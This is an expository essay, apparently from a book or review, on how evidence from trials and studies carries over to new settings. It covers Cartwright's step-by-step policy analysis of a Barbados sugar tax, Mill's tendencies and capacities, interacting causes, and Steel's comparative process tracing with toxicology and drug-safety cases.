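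### A tax on sugary drinks

Cartwright, Munro and Kelters (2025), in *Does this policy work here?*, a guide for policymakers, apply the search for conditions to each step of a policy instead of to the policy as a whole. Their main example is a tax on sugary drinks in Barbados. They begin with what planners call a theory of change, a diagram of the steps by which a policy should reach its goal:

tax introduced → officials collect it → manufacturers raise prices → shops raise prices → people buy fewer sugary drinks

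An arrow by itself gives a planner little to check, so Cartwright and colleagues want her to list the support factors for each one, the derailers that would stop the cause from producing its effect, and the detractors that would only weaken it. One detractor in Barbados was that some manufacturers found cheaper ways to make their drinks and so did not need to raise prices as much. Cartwright and colleagues admit that they can't think of anything the government could have done in advance to prevent this.

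A safeguard is a measure that prevents something from weakening a cause's effect. Munro, who studies child protection, gives an example. A British agency replaced managers' checks of case files with conversations between managers and social workers, hoping that praise and criticism would improve practice. A shortage of time could weaken the effect. The safeguard was for managers to make time for the conversations, which would encourage the social workers to make time for the new methods.

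These categories overlap. Cartwright and colleagues acknowledge that one can treat a derailer as the absence of a support factor. Mackie's sprinkler, for example, would be a derailer, but his formula includes its absence among the conditions for the fire. The separate headings are still useful because someone who asks only what a policy needs may overlook what could stop it from working.

The planner should also describe the activity, that is, what the cause does to bring about its effect. Here the last arrow turns out to stand for two different processes. A higher price can make a drink a worse bargain. But the government of Barbados presented the tax as a health measure, so a higher price can also remind people that sugary drinks are bad for them. The two processes need different support factors:

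| For the price to put people off | For the price to act as a warning |
|---|---|
| They try to get the most satisfaction from what they buy | They care about their health |
| They notice the price rise | They notice the price rise |
| They mind paying more | They connect the price rise with the tax |
| The extra cost outweighs their enjoyment of the drinks | They remember the health warnings |

The only condition the two lists share is that people notice the price rise. A country that copied the tax during high inflation might therefore lose both effects, because customers would hardly notice one more increase. A country that introduced it quietly to raise revenue could keep the price effect but would probably lose the warning effect. If people already knew about the risks and didn't care, more publicity would not help, but a higher tax might.

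Finally, the planner should name the tendency principle behind each activity, a general truth about what such a cause tends to do. If a warning works because people avoid what they think will hurt them, the government should talk about diabetes and heart disease. If it works because people pursue what they think will do them good, the government should talk about feeling well and living longer.

The results from Barbados show that another country could learn little from a single figure for the effect of a tax on sugary drinks. The finance minister announced the 10 per cent tax in June 2015, citing the country's high rate of diabetes, and it took effect that September. *Evidence of a health risk ‘signalling effect’*, which looked for the warning effect, reports earlier findings that sugary drinks became 5.9 per cent more expensive and that their sales at one large grocery chain fell by 4.3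 per cent. Either the higher price or the health warning could have caused the fall in sales.

Other details help to separate the effects of price and publicity. *Insights on the Influence of Sugar Taxes on Obesity Prevention Efforts*, a review of such taxes, reports that sales of cheaper sugary drinks rose, which suggests that some customers switched brands. That looks like a response to price, since a health warning is no reason to prefer cheap cola to expensive cola. The guide's diagram leaves out this response, in which people react to the price without cutting down on sugar. Timing could also help. If people had started to buy less between June and September, before the tax could have raised prices, publicity would be a likelier reason.

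### Evidence for each step

Once the planner has her lists, Cartwright and colleagues advise her to take a separate page for each step and collect evidence in eight columns:

- whether the cause occurs;
- whether the effect occurs;
- whether other causes could account for the effect;
- whether its size and timing are right;
- whether the support factors are present;
- whether derailers and detractors are absent, or safeguards hold them off;
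- whether the activity takes place and its tendency principle operates;
- whether local institutions and customs allow the step at all.

Most of these facts are stronger evidence against a step than for it. If shops don't raise their prices, a price rise can't reduce sales, but raising prices doesn't guarantee that sales will fall. Several columns must also stay empty until the policy has run, because nobody can observe the size or timing of an effect before it happens. The method therefore gives more evidence to someone evaluating a policy afterwards than to someone deciding whether to copy it.

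Evidence can be false or irrelevant, so Cartwright and colleagues ask planners to write down a factual claim and a relevance claim for each piece of evidence. In their guide's example, someone cites high gym membership to show that people in a town care about their health. The membership figures may be wrong, or they may be right but have little to do with health, if people join gyms mainly to look good (a motive not in the guide). The planner can then map which claims rest on which others, so that if one proves doubtful, she can see how much of the argument depends on it.

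According to the guide, a theory of change is no stronger than its weakest step. It is usually weaker. If the planner is 90 per cent confident in each of the four steps of the drinks tax, and the steps succeed or fail independently, she should be only about 66 per cent confident in the whole chain (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). A second route helps, because the last step can succeed through either the price or the warning.

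The theory behind these columns comes from *Causal Processes and their Warrant* (Cartwright, Munro and Pemberton, 2026). The book is about whether a policy caused an outcome, or will cause it, in a single case, at one place and time. Philosophers have often defined causation by a single feature, such as that the effect would not have happened without the cause. In the introduction, Cartwright and colleagues call such definitions thin and offer a much more informative "thick" theory. It combines seven accounts of causation, covering formal relations, step-by-step processes, INUS conditions, activities, tendency principles, equations for the particular situation, and the underlying social systems that make a process possible.

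This is useful in practice because different features of causation point to different kinds of evidence. A blog post about the book gives the example of a child protection agency that adopts a new way of working. An evaluator should check the case records for signs that social workers used it. If there are none, the process may have broken down at that point, and any improvement in children's lives would more likely have another cause. Comparing outcomes before and after the change could easily miss this.

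The emphasis has also moved from predicting whether a policy will work towards making it work. In February 2026 CHESS, the Durham University research centre that publishes the guide, issued a revised version, retitled *Can I make this policy work here?* It published a companion guide about an HIV policy in South Africa the same month.

### How far the method can be trusted

Nobody can show that a list of support factors is complete. Cartwright and colleagues accept this, describing any theory of change as tentative and expecting planners to revise it as evidence comes in. They add that planners who don't know which support factors a step requires can't have strong grounds for expecting it to succeed or to fail. The method is therefore least useful for poorly understood policies, where people most need help.

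Cartwright is more hopeful in her 2012 address and says that people who know what they need can search for it and will often find it. Her example is the evaluator Howard White, who learned about the role of Bangladeshi mothers-in-law by reading anthropologists. But mothers-in-law were at most one of several reasons the project did so little, so the example also shows how a search can end too early, with the first plausible condition. Cartwright and Pemberton (2020), in *Causal processes*, are more cautious about their own diagram of how stricter rules for English social workers may have harmed children. They say that they drew it from the armchair, that other explanations are just as plausible in advance, and that only empirical research can show which is right.

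A study spread over many settings, like Page's experiment with comments on exam papers, has the advantage that it does not need a list of support factors. Where such studies exist, an official should probably start with them, then use the list to look for ways her setting falls outside the range they covered.

The method also gives no effect size. Cartwright and colleagues grade the grounds for a prediction as weak, moderately weak or strong because, they say, planners seldom have good reasons for the exact probabilities that formal methods require. They are happy to use good figures where these exist. Their defence of grading evidence in words is fair, but officials choosing between policies also need some idea of how much each will achieve. In the reading example, the grounds for saying that the programme works for some children are equally strong in both places, although the average effect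 is six times as large in one as in the other.

Weinberger considers a harder case, in which California found enough qualified teachers to run the policy, but fewer per pupil than in Tennessee. The effect might have been somewhat smaller, or better teachers might have made up the difference, or the classes might have been too big for even good teachers to help much. We can't tell which from a list of support factors. He concludes that the horizontal search is better for ruling policies out than for justifying them, which seems right. An official who learns that a necessary condition is missing can reject the policy or supply the condition, but even if she finds every condition on her list, she still doesn't know how large the effect will be or whether the list is complete.

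The list depends on people's judgement, and the people who know a place best are often the ones who proposed the policy or will have to run it. Hardie and Cartwright suggest a premortem, in which planners imagine that the policy has failed and ask how it happened. They intend this to counter the temptation to avoid a question, such as whether there will be enough teachers, because the answer is so obviously going to be unwelcome. They admit that such tips have little theory behind them and work for some people but not for others.

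The 2025 guide offers better protection, because when planners write down every claim and its relevance, sceptical colleagues have something specific to challenge. But it still relies on people's judgements about causes. Weinberger observes that these are not generally reliable, which is why researchers run trials. He would prefer to rely less on intuition and test ideas about how a policy works by measuring the mediators in the original study.

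The guide reports no test of whether people who use it make better predictions. The main case study in the 2026 book is Signs of Safety, a child protection programme. According to CHESS's *Providing Credible Evidence For Singular Causal Claims*, Munro had already been involved with the programme as a researcher. Her knowledge of it makes the example richer, but also makes it hard to judge how well the method would serve an ordinary official. A direct test would not be difficult. Before a trial in a new place, researchers could give the guide to one of two groups of officials, ask both to predict the result, and see which group came closer.

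## Can knowing what a cause tends to do carry a result to a new setting?

An engineer can predict how a new bridge will bear its load without testing an identical one, because she knows what each force contributes and how forces combine. If policies and medicines behaved like forces, a new setting would not have to resemble the study. An official could combine the contribution a policy made in the study with everything else affecting the outcome in her town, and work out the result. The nineteenth-century philosopher and economist John Stuart Mill described this kind of reasoning, and Cartwright has developed it into an account of when a trial's result will hold elsewhere.

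### Tendencies and contributions

Mill noticed that a cause can have its full effect even when its usual result does not appear. In his chapter *Of the Composition of Causes*, one force pushes a body north while another pushes it east, and the body ends up exactly where it would have been if the forces had acted one after the other. Two equal forces in opposite directions leave the body where it started, although each has had its full effect. Mill speaks of a composition of causes whenever the joint effect is the sum of the separate effects.

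Mill, in *A System of Logic*, concludes that a causal law should state what a cause tends to do, since what actually happens depends on other causes too. The law that heavy bodies tend to fall applies even to a balloon, because gravity pulls on it while the air holds it up. Without the word "tend", the balloon would look like an exception. In his *Essays on Some Unsettled Questions of Political Economy*, Mill describes a tendency as "a power acting with a certain intensity" in some direction. He thinks people who generalise usually go wrong by predicting a result when they have grounds only for a tendency.

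Cartwright's word for such a power is capacity, and she set out her account in the book *Nature's Capacities and Their Measurement* (Cartwright, 1989). A capacity is a relatively stable power to contribute to an effect, which other causes may outweigh. Cartwright (2009), in *What are randomised controlled trials good for?*, gives gravity as the model. A body of mass M gives any other body at distance r an acceleration of GM/r² towards itself, where G is a constant, whatever else is acting on that other body. (Philosophers disagree about whether capacities are real features of things or a way of summarising regularities, but the inference needs only a stable contribution.)

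On this account, a cause's contribution carries over to the new setting, but the observed outcome may not. Suppose tutoring adds 4 points to any pupil's exam score, so scores in the study rise from 60 to 64. In the target town, scores also start at 60, but a long school closure lowers every pupil's score by 10 points, so tutored pupils score 54. An official who expected scores to rise would think that tutoring had failed, but without tutoring, scores would have fallen to 50.

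In this example the contributions are numbers that one can simply add. Forces also have a direction, so they follow a different rule. Suppose someone attaches a new rope to a cart and pulls with 3 units of force, while another rope is already pulling with 4:

| Direction of the existing pull | Total pull with the new rope | Change in the total |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the new pull | 7 | +3 |
| At right angles to it | 5 | +1 |
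| Opposite to it | 1 | −3 |

(The middle row uses Pythagoras's theorem, since 3² + 4² = 5².) The new rope contributes the same pull in every row, but it can raise or lower the total. Cartwright gives the example of a magnet held above a falling body, which reduces the body's acceleration. A constant contribution therefore does not guarantee a constant effect on what the researcher measures, so she also has to know how contributions combine.

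### Idealised experiments and ordinary trials

Untying the old rope is the simplest way to find out what the new one contributes. The total pull is then 3 units in the direction of the new rope. Cartwright calls such an experiment Galilean. The experimenter removes every other influence, or calculates its effect and subtracts it, leaving only what the cause produces on its own.

An experiment that isolates a cause removes the other causes that will act alongside it elsewhere. Concluding that the cause will contribute the same amount when they are present requires a further inference. Physicists can defend this inference because they have combined forces in many ways and found that the totals match their predictions. Cartwright stresses that Galileo's results carry over to new settings so well because of centuries of such work, and that one clean experiment would not have been enough.

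Economists attempt something similar in the laboratory by having people play games for money with little else at stake. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, each player earns more by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both earn more if neither betrays than if both do. If the players betray each other, economists learn something about what people do when money is nearly all they have to gain. Mill defended economic theory on the same grounds. Economists write as though people wanted only wealth, apart from their dislike of work and taste for present luxuries. Mill says no economist was ever absurd enough to believe this, but that one has to study each motive separately before working out their combined effect.

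Other motives can matter more than a financial incentive. In *Evidence*, a collection of her papers, Cartwright discusses plans for American insurers to reward people on the Florida coast for making their houses safer, for instance by rebuilding the roof. She suspects that for rich owners of beach houses, the nuisance of having builders around for months would outweigh any realistic discount. The discount may still attract them, just as it would in the laboratory, without leading to many new roofs.

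An ordinary randomised trial leaves the other influences in place, and they can affect the difference between the groups. In a trial of the new rope on 100 carts, the existing pull might be in the same direction as the new one on 50 carts and at right angles to it on the other 50. The average effect on the total pull would be 2 units, although the rope does not contribute 2 units to any cart. In a target setting where the existing pull is at right angles on half the carts and opposite on the rest, the average effect would be −1 unit.

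If pulls combined like the exam points, the trial would have measured the contribution exactly, since every cart would have gained 3 units. But the researcher could not have learned from the average which rule applied. Cartwright concludes that a trial measures a cause's average contribution if the cause has a stable contribution, and that researchers need other evidence to show that it does.

### From one trial to a new place

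Cartwright places the claim that a treatment has a capacity between the claims that it worked somewhere and that it will work for us. For example, a good trial at one clinic might find that aspirin relieved headaches. Cartwright says that an ideal trial "clinches" this conclusion about its own patients, meaning that the conclusion follows logically if the trial's assumptions hold.

The next claim is that aspirin relieves headaches across a wide range of people and circumstances. No single study can prove this. Cartwright says that in physics, such claims rest mainly on large collections of varied results, each of which only "vouches" for the conclusion, or gives it some support. She thinks even a handful of trials would not be enough by themselves. In *The limitations of randomized controlled trials*, Cartwright and Munro (2010) object that many official guides give a policy their highest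 grade based on two good studies.

The variety of the studies matters more than their number. Mill explains that once researchers have ruled out mistakes, repeating an experiment under the same conditions adds almost nothing. They learn more from a single case that lacks some circumstance all the earlier cases shared. A second aspirin trial at the same clinic would mainly guard against error, while a trial among much older patients, or people taking other medicines, could show whether the effect depends on age or on those medicines.

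Researchers also need some understanding of why the treatment should work. Aspirin reduces the body's production of substances that make nerves more sensitive to pain. Nearly everyone's body makes these substances, so researchers have reason to expect aspirin to relieve pain in people no trial has included. Cartwright (2009), in *What is this thing called 'efficacy'?*, compares this kind of knowledge to the theory of forces in mechanics, which gives engineers reason to expect a force to make the same contribution outside the laboratory. She complains that advocates of evidence-based policy often want to replace such theories with trials because the theories are controversial. They have a point, since she admits that theory is hard to build and unreliable. But someone who has only the trial at the clinic has no reason to expect the same result in patients with the same chemistry rather than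 in patients with the same postcode.

To conclude that aspirin will contribute to a particular patient's relief, the doctor needs to know local facts, such as whether the patient can absorb the tablet and whether the other support factors are present. Superficial similarity to the study is a poor guide to these facts. Cartwright has tried British pound coins in American vending machines that look just like British ones, and the coins have never worked. Even if aspirin does contribute, a patient who spends the day next to a pneumatic drill may still have a headache at the end of it.

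### When causes interact

Mill knew that the combined effect of several causes is not always the sum of their separate effects. Nobody who had studied hydrogen and oxygen separately could have worked out the properties of water. He says weight is the only property of the two gases that adds up in the compound. He thought such cases were rarer than additive ones, but he believed they occur in the mind as well as in chemistry. Several simple feelings can merge into a passion that resembles none of them.

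Interactions can be much less dramatic than this. Suppose tutoring alone adds 4 points to a pupil's score and a homework club alone adds 3, but pupils who do both get tired and gain only 4 in total. Let T be 1 for a pupil with tutoring and 0 otherwise, let H do the same for the homework club, and let a be the score without either. Then

score = a + 4T + 3H − 3TH

The last term is the interaction. A trial in a city without homework clubs would find that tutoring adds 4 points, but tutoring would add only 1 point in a town where every pupil goes to a club.

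Researchers can discover this by comparing four groups of pupils, who receive tutoring, the club, both or neither. If the pattern is stable, they can then predict the average effect of tutoring in any town where they know what share of pupils attend the club. Where 60 of every 100 pupils attend, those 60 gain 1 point each from tutoring and the other 40 gain 4, so the average effect is 2.2 points. Researchers can still predict effects when causes interact, but someone has to study the causes in combination.

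Ten causes, each present or absent, can combine in 1,024 ways. If their contributions add, a researcher who knows the baseline and the ten separate contributions can predict the result of every combination. If the causes may interact in any way, she might have to test every combination. Capacities are appealing largely because they can reduce the testing needed, which also makes it tempting to assume without checking that contributions add.

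Causes can also combine by simple rules other than addition. Two pairs of sunglasses that each let through half the light will together let through a quarter. The first pair removes 50% of the original light and the second removes only 25%, but each pair halves the light that reaches it. So whether a cause's contribution looks stable can depend on how we describe it.

### Causes with no stable contribution

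Cartwright supplies much of the case against relying on capacities in social policy. One of her examples is one of Rube Goldberg's absurdly complicated cartoon machines, in which flying a kite opens a small door. An experimenter could fly the kite many times and find an exact equation for how far the door opens at each height. The equation would be true of this machine but would not apply elsewhere, because kites do not normally open doors. Social programmes may also work through a local arrangement, in their case of offices, laws and customs. Cartwright thinks that many causes are so entangled with their surroundings that nobody can separate what each one contributes.

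The evidence on class size is mixed. In California, Jepsen and Rivkin found that smaller classes raised scores while inexperienced teachers lowered them, as one would expect if each made its own contribution. In Kenya, much smaller classes brought no significant gain to pupils who kept their permanent teachers, and those teachers reduced their effort. If they did so because they had been given help, their reduced effort was itself an effect of the programme. It then seems more accurate to say that the effect of smaller classes depends on how teachers respond to them than to say that smaller classes helped these pupils and the reduced effort cancelled the benefit.

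Some causes have opposite effects in different people. Cartwright notes that certain antidepressants have done well in trials, yet doctors believe they relieve depression in some teenagers and deepen it in others. If so, no single contribution describes what these drugs do to teenagers in general.

Cartwright and Munro reply that capacities are almost always the right idea for policy predictions, if any idea is. Where a treatment has no capacity, Cartwright sees little reason to expect it to work elsewhere, unless the people in the trial represent the target. She accepts the objection and concludes that many predictions about social policy have less support than their authors suppose.

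Requiring a stable capacity is mostly right but a little too strict. Cartwright and Hardie's three-premise argument does not require one, only a causal principle and support factors that the target shares with the study. A doctor who knew which teenagers benefited from an antidepressant could prescribe it to similar teenagers in another city, even though it harmed others and so made no stable contribution across all teenagers. But she would have to know what distinguishes the teenagers who benefit.

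### How to test a hidden contribution

An experimenter can sometimes detect what a cause contributes even when something else outweighs it. If a drug does nothing and a defender of its capacity says that something else outweighed it, her explanation may therefore be testable. In Mill's example, someone tries to lift a three-ton body with a force of one ton. The body stays where it is, but on a scale it now weighs only two tons. If someone adds a second upward force of slightly more than two tons, the body rises, although the second force could not have lifted it alone.

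Mill thought such tests were seldom possible in medicine. His example was whether mercury cures a certain disease. Many causes affect recovery, so some patients will recover without mercury and others will take it and stay ill. To isolate mercury's effect, a doctor would have to compare two patients who were alike in every other way, and Mill doubted that two such patients had ever existed. He made an exception for a few remedies, such as quinine and lime juice, which are strong enough to succeed in most cases despite opposing causes. For the rest, he preferred to reason from the known properties of the drug and the body.

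Randomised trials have since removed much of this difficulty, because they need only groups that are alike on average. A trial alone cannot establish a capacity, but it can severely test a claim about one. Suppose someone claims that tutoring adds 4 points for any pupil with free afternoons. If a large, well-run trial among such pupils finds an average effect close to zero, the claim is false.

Knowing what a cause tends to do can carry a result to a new setting only if the claim about that tendency specifies in advance where it applies and which conditions it needs. If its defender can add a new condition after every failure, no trial could refute it. Mill's account offers some protection, because he insists that interfering causes have laws of their own. If the defender blames pupils' tiredness for a disappointing result, she should expect tired pupils to benefit less in other places too,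 and researchers can check whether they do. Cartwright concedes that nobody has set out an explicit method for establishing capacities, even in physics. The objection that such claims can't be refuted therefore succeeds against loosely stated capacities, which are common in policy debates, but not against precise ones.

### Contributions and their rivals

An official who knows exactly what a policy contributes to an outcome still can't predict that outcome without knowing what other causes affect it. Mill compares someone who understands only the general causes to a geographer who can give the latitude and longitude of every place but can't help a navigator work out where his ship is.

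Often, though, the official needs only the difference that the policy will make. If contributions add, the other causes cancel out of that difference, as they do in a comparison of the two groups in a trial. She can then expect scores to be 4 points higher than they would have been without tutoring, even if she doesn't know whether they will rise or fall. That may be enough for her to choose between tutoring and another programme at the same price.

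But sometimes a contribution has to reach a threshold before it does any good. Mill's one-ton pull will not lift the body off the ground unless another force supplies the rest. Similarly, a bursary that covers a third of a school's fees may not get a child into school if the family cannot pay the rest.

The policy may also change the other causes. Cartwright observes that people who think in terms of capacities tend to rely on the policy having a positive influence. They look out only for strong opposing causes or for damage to the system, such as taking a sledgehammer to the vending machine. California's policy created an opposing cause, the shortage of qualified teachers, and an official who assumed that the policy would leave the other causes unchanged would have missed it.

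Mill worried about causes that nobody has thought of, since careful reasoning from the known ones gives no protection against them. He also warned that people take a theory's neatness as evidence of its truth, and so become less likely to suspect that something is missing. He was not much troubled by known opposing causes, which he compared to friction. Engineers at first allowed for friction by guesswork and later learned to calculate it.

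His remedy was to compare a theory's predictions with what actually happened, and to treat any gap as a possible sign of an overlooked cause. Before adopting anything new, an official can do this with a programme her town has already tried. She can predict the result from the programme's known contribution and the other causes on her list, then compare her prediction with the records. If scores rose by 1 point when she predicted 5, either the programme contributes less in her town than elsewhere or her list is incomplete. She should find out which before she relies on the same reasoning for tutoring.

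## How can one tell that the target is similar without already knowing the answer?

An official can check her predictions against past records only for programmes her town has already tried. Before adopting a new one, she needs another way to show that the town resembles the study population in the respects that matter. Finding out how the programme works in the town would be the most direct way, but it would also make the study unnecessary.

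Critics of animal experiments argue that results from animals justify a conclusion about people only if the animals resemble people in every relevant respect, and that they never do. Reiss attributes this view to the philosophers Hugh LaFollette and Niall Shanks, who wrote *Brute Science* (1996), a book about such experiments. Daniel Steel, a philosopher of science, named the problem of establishing similarity the "extrapolator's circle" in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). Trott's review of the book, *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, quotes Steel's challenge to explain how researchers could know that two populations are similar "without already knowing the causal relationship in the target".

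Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, explains the circle with a chain of three variables, like the one from tutoring to practice to exam scores. To confirm that this chain exists in a new town, a researcher would have to learn that tutoring makes pupils there practise more and that practice raises their scores. She would then know that tutoring raises scores there, so the original study would have added nothing.

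A solution to this circularity must therefore work with only partial knowledge of the target. Steel adds that it must work even when the two populations differ in some relevant respects, because they nearly always do.

### Assuming similarity by default

One response is to shift the burden of proof. Many advocates of evidence-based medicine tell doctors to apply a trial's result to their own patients unless there is a compelling reason not to. If a drug cut deaths by a fifth in the trial, the doctor should expect it to cut deaths by a fifth among her patients. Philosophers call this simple extrapolation, or simple induction.

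In *Rationality and the generalization of randomized controlled trial evidence*, Fuller questions both the rule and the assumption behind it, that relative effects such as "a fifth fewer deaths" stay the same from one population to another. Nothing in mathematics or medical theory guarantees this. The rule is also an argument from ignorance, since anyone who follows it treats a lack of evidence for a difference as evidence that there is none. That would be reasonable if someone had looked for a difference and would probably have found one if it existed. But if a trial excluded everyone over 65 and nobody has studied older patients, there will be no evidence of a difference whether or not the drug is safe for them.

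Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, report that the arthritis drug benoxaprofen did well in trials among people aged 18 to 65, then killed a significant number of elderly patients in routine use. The liver breaks down the drug, and frail old people have weaker livers, so doctors had reason to doubt that the trial results would carry over. It is unclear whether that reason would have counted as compelling before anyone died. Reiss argues that the rule permits no extrapolations if any reason for doubt is enough to block one, because there are always differences, and permits many bad ones if the reason must be compelling.

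Trott adds that the rule rewards ignorance, because researchers who know less about the two populations can name fewer differences between them and so are freer to extrapolate.

The rule also leaves out the stakes. Suppose a drug would do 10 units of good if the trial's result held for a group of patients, and 30 units of harm if it did not. A doctor should prescribe it only if she is more than 75 per cent confident that the result holds, since at 75 per cent the expected good and harm are both 7.5 units. Having no compelling reason to doubt the result justifies much less confidence than that.

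### Rats, mice and a mould toxin

Steel's answer is comparative process tracing. Researchers first work out, step by step, how the cause produces its effect in the study population. They then compare that population with the target only at the steps where the two are likely to differ in ways that matter.

His main example is aflatoxin B1, a poison produced by mould on spoiled food. People exposed to it had high rates of liver cancer, but many of them also had hepatitis B, a leading cause of liver cancer. A trial that gave people aflatoxin would have been unethical. In animal experiments, aflatoxin caused liver cancer in rats but not in mice, so researchers had to find out which animal was the better model for humans.

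Researchers began with how aflatoxin works in rats. In the first phase of metabolism, the body turns the poison into a product that can damage DNA. A second phase can make this product harmless, but this phase does not work very well in rats. The remaining product binds to the DNA in liver cells at guanine, one of DNA's four bases, and forms DNA adducts. Cells with this damage mutate unusually often, with adenine–thymine pairs replacing guanine–cytosine pairs. Researchers found the same mutations in activated cancer genes of exposed rats, but not in those of unexposed rats.

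Metabolism was an obvious place to look for differences between species, because the way a body processes a chemical often determines whether it causes cancer. The comparison came out as follows:

| Stage | Rats | Mice | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| First phase makes the harmful product | Yes | Yes, and faster | Yes |
| Second phase makes it harmless | Not very effectively | Extremely effectively | Not very effectively |
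| DNA damage | Found in living animals | Less like the human pattern | Found in cells in the laboratory |
| Liver cancer from aflatoxin | Yes | No | The question |

Someone who compared only the first phase would have found no important difference between the species, and might even have expected mice to be at greater risk. The second phase explains why mice escape, and because humans resemble rats in that phase, Steel concludes that the rat is the better model.

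He also tentatively concludes that the risk to humans might be at least as high as the risk to rats, because human cells had considerably more DNA adducts than rat cells. Trott points out that the human cells were in a laboratory dish, while the rat cells were in living rats. The dish itself might account for the difference, and checking this would require testing rat cells in a dish too.

### Why a late stage can stand in for earlier ones

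Researchers did not have to compare every step. In simplified form, the chain is

exposure → harmful product → product left after the second phase → DNA damage → mutations → cancer

If more exposure leads to more DNA damage in human cells, the earlier steps must be carrying the poison's effect forward, so there is no need to inspect each one. They may differ from the steps in rats, but not in a way that stops the poison from acting. If exposure causes no DNA damage, something earlier in the chain must have blocked the effect.

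The comparison covers only the steps before the stage that researchers inspect, so it cannot show that DNA damage leads to cancer in humans. For that, they rely on what happens in rats and on whatever reason they have to think the last steps are alike in both species.

Pérez-González and Iranzo (2021), in *Assessing the role of evidence of mechanisms in causal extrapolation*, set out two conditions that Steel places on this shortcut. First, the earlier stages must leave a distinctive mark on the later one. DNA adducts meet this condition well because they contain the product that the body makes from aflatoxin. Second, no path from cause to effect can bypass the stage researchers inspect.

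The second condition can fail without anyone noticing. Williamson (2019), in *Establishing causal claims in medicine*, describes the case of DEHP, a chemical that softens plastics. By 1982 researchers had established that it caused cancer in animals. In 2000 the International Agency for Research on Cancer lowered its rating of the danger to humans, because the chemical seemed to cause liver tumours in rodents through a process that did not matter in people. By 2011 researchers had evidence of other pathways, some of which did matter in people, and the agency raised the rating again.

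Even when both conditions hold, Steel's formal result gives no effect size, and neither do Cartwright and Hardie's three premises. According to *Comparative process tracing* (Russo, 2009), the result assumes that the cause does not work through several mechanisms that push the outcome in opposite directions. Researchers can then infer that the cause raises the outcome in the target if at least some members of the target have an unbroken mechanism.

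The assumption about opposing mechanisms often fails outside toxicology. Pérez-González and Iranzo give the example of exercise, which burns calories and makes soldiers on regulated meals lose weight. Exercise also increases appetite, so people who choose their own meals may lose no weight or even gain some. A researcher who compared only how the two groups burn calories would find them alike and wrongly predict that both would lose weight.

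### Did the human cells make the rats unnecessary?

Howick and colleagues deny that Steel has escaped the circle. Researchers studied humans as well as rodents to show that the first phase of metabolism was similar, and they needed human evidence for the second phase too. Howick and colleagues argue that the human studies made the rat studies redundant. They also complain that one of the human studies only tested blood samples in the laboratory and did not look at anyone's health.

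The second complaint undermines the first, because if the human studies did not look at anyone's health, they could not have shown by themselves that aflatoxin gives people cancer. Researchers needed the rats for evidence that this kind of DNA damage leads to tumours in a living body, and the human samples for evidence that people are more like rats than like mice. Their knowledge of the target was therefore only partial, as Steel requires.

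The agency's verdict on benzo[a]pyrene, a chemical in tobacco smoke, is a clearer example of the same point. Williamson reports that no human study had measured both people's exposure to this chemical and their rates of cancer. The agency concluded that benzo[a]pyrene causes cancer in humans from excellent animal studies, a detailed account of how the chemical caused cancer in animals, and strong evidence that the human mechanisms were similar. It is hard to see how it could have reached this conclusion without the animal studies.

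### Mechanisms that misled medicine

Howick and colleagues raise a stronger objection when they ask how researchers can know that they have found the right stage to compare. Doctors once gave heart-attack patients drugs to suppress extra heartbeats, which they believed could lead to sudden death. But in a large trial, 4.5 per cent of the patients who took encainide or flecainide died of cardiac arrest or an irregular heartbeat, compared with 1.2 per cent of those who took a placebo. The drugs had activated another mechanism that nobody had suspected.

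This case shows how easily a causal path can bypass the stage that researchers are watching. The extra beats seemed to come just before the outcome, where Steel would advise looking, but monitoring them did not help researchers foresee the deaths. The case was not a failed extrapolation from one population to another, because no earlier trial had shown that these drugs saved lives.

Knowledge of a mechanism can also fail to carry over from the laboratory. The herbal remedy St John's wort increases the activity of enzymes that break down about half of all known drugs, including many steroids. But a clinical study did not find the expected reduction in certain steroid hormones among people who took it, presumably because the body compensated. Drugs for epilepsy can both prevent and cause seizures, just as antidepressants seem to help some teenagers and harm others.

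Some philosophers nevertheless hold that extrapolation always requires evidence of mechanisms, but Pérez-González and Iranzo disagree. Such evidence can suggest which groups to compare, as when researchers tested a treatment for high blood pressure in separate ethnic groups because the causes of the condition seemed to differ between them. But the trial's results show whether the groups respond differently, and the researchers could have chosen the groups from earlier statistics or doctors' experience. Pérez-González and Iranzo are right that the results of a study as varied as Page's experiment with comments on exam papers can be extrapolated without evidence of mechanisms, at least to targets within the range the study covered.

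Pérez-González and Iranzo trust evidence of mechanisms more when it counts against an extrapolation. To show that two mechanisms are similar enough, researchers have to check most of the places where they might differ, but a single relevant difference shows that they are not. Williamson gives the example of d-limonene, a chemical in citrus peel that causes cancer in male rats. The cancer depends on a protein that only male rats have, so the rat experiments gave no reason to expect it in people.

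His paper also shows how much harder it is to establish similarity. In 1933 the pathologist Nikolai Anitschkow had compelling evidence that dietary cholesterol damaged the arteries of rabbits, and that humans had the same mechanism. But rats and several other non-herbivores did not show the effect. They might have had a second mechanism that counteracted the first, and humans might have had one too.

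Using a difference in mechanisms to rule out an effect in the target is not quite as safe as Pérez-González and Iranzo suggest. They argue that an unknown mechanism could overturn a negative verdict only if it exactly cancelled out the difference researchers had found, which is unlikely. That is true if the question is whether the effect is the same size in both populations. But if the question is only whether a chemical causes cancer in people, any other pathway by which it does so will overturn the verdict, as happened with DEHP. Finding a difference removes one reason to expect the effect, but does not show that the effect is absent in the target.

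### Three levels of difference

Economists often allow for differences between populations by measuring the moderators in both and adjusting the average effect to the target's mix. Khosrowi objects that populations can differ at three levels, and that this adjustment deals with only one of them:

- **Distribution.** A moderator may be more common in one population than in the other.
- **Parameters.** The same moderator may change the effect by a different amount, or in the opposite direction.
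- **Structure.** The cause may have no path to the outcome in one of the populations.

He shows the problem with an equation that has an interaction term, like the one for tutoring and homework clubs:

Y = c + bX + gWX + v

Here Y is a pupil's exam score, X stands for a new course and W for catch-up lessons (each is 1 for pupils who attend and 0 for the rest), c is a baseline and v is everything else. The effect of the course on a pupil is b + gW, so g measures how much the catch-up lessons change that effect.

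Suppose that b is 2 points and g is 4 in the study, where half the pupils attend catch-up lessons. The average effect of the course is then 4 points. In each of three other towns, only a quarter of pupils attend them:

| Town | Effect on each pupil | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Differs from the study only in attendance | 2 + 4W | 3 points |
| Pupils in catch-up lessons suffer from the stigma | 2 − 4W | 1 point |
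| The exam does not cover the course | 0 | 0 points |

An official who adjusted only for attendance would predict 3 points in all three towns. Khosrowi's own example is stigma, which can make extra teaching harmful in one place although it helps in another.

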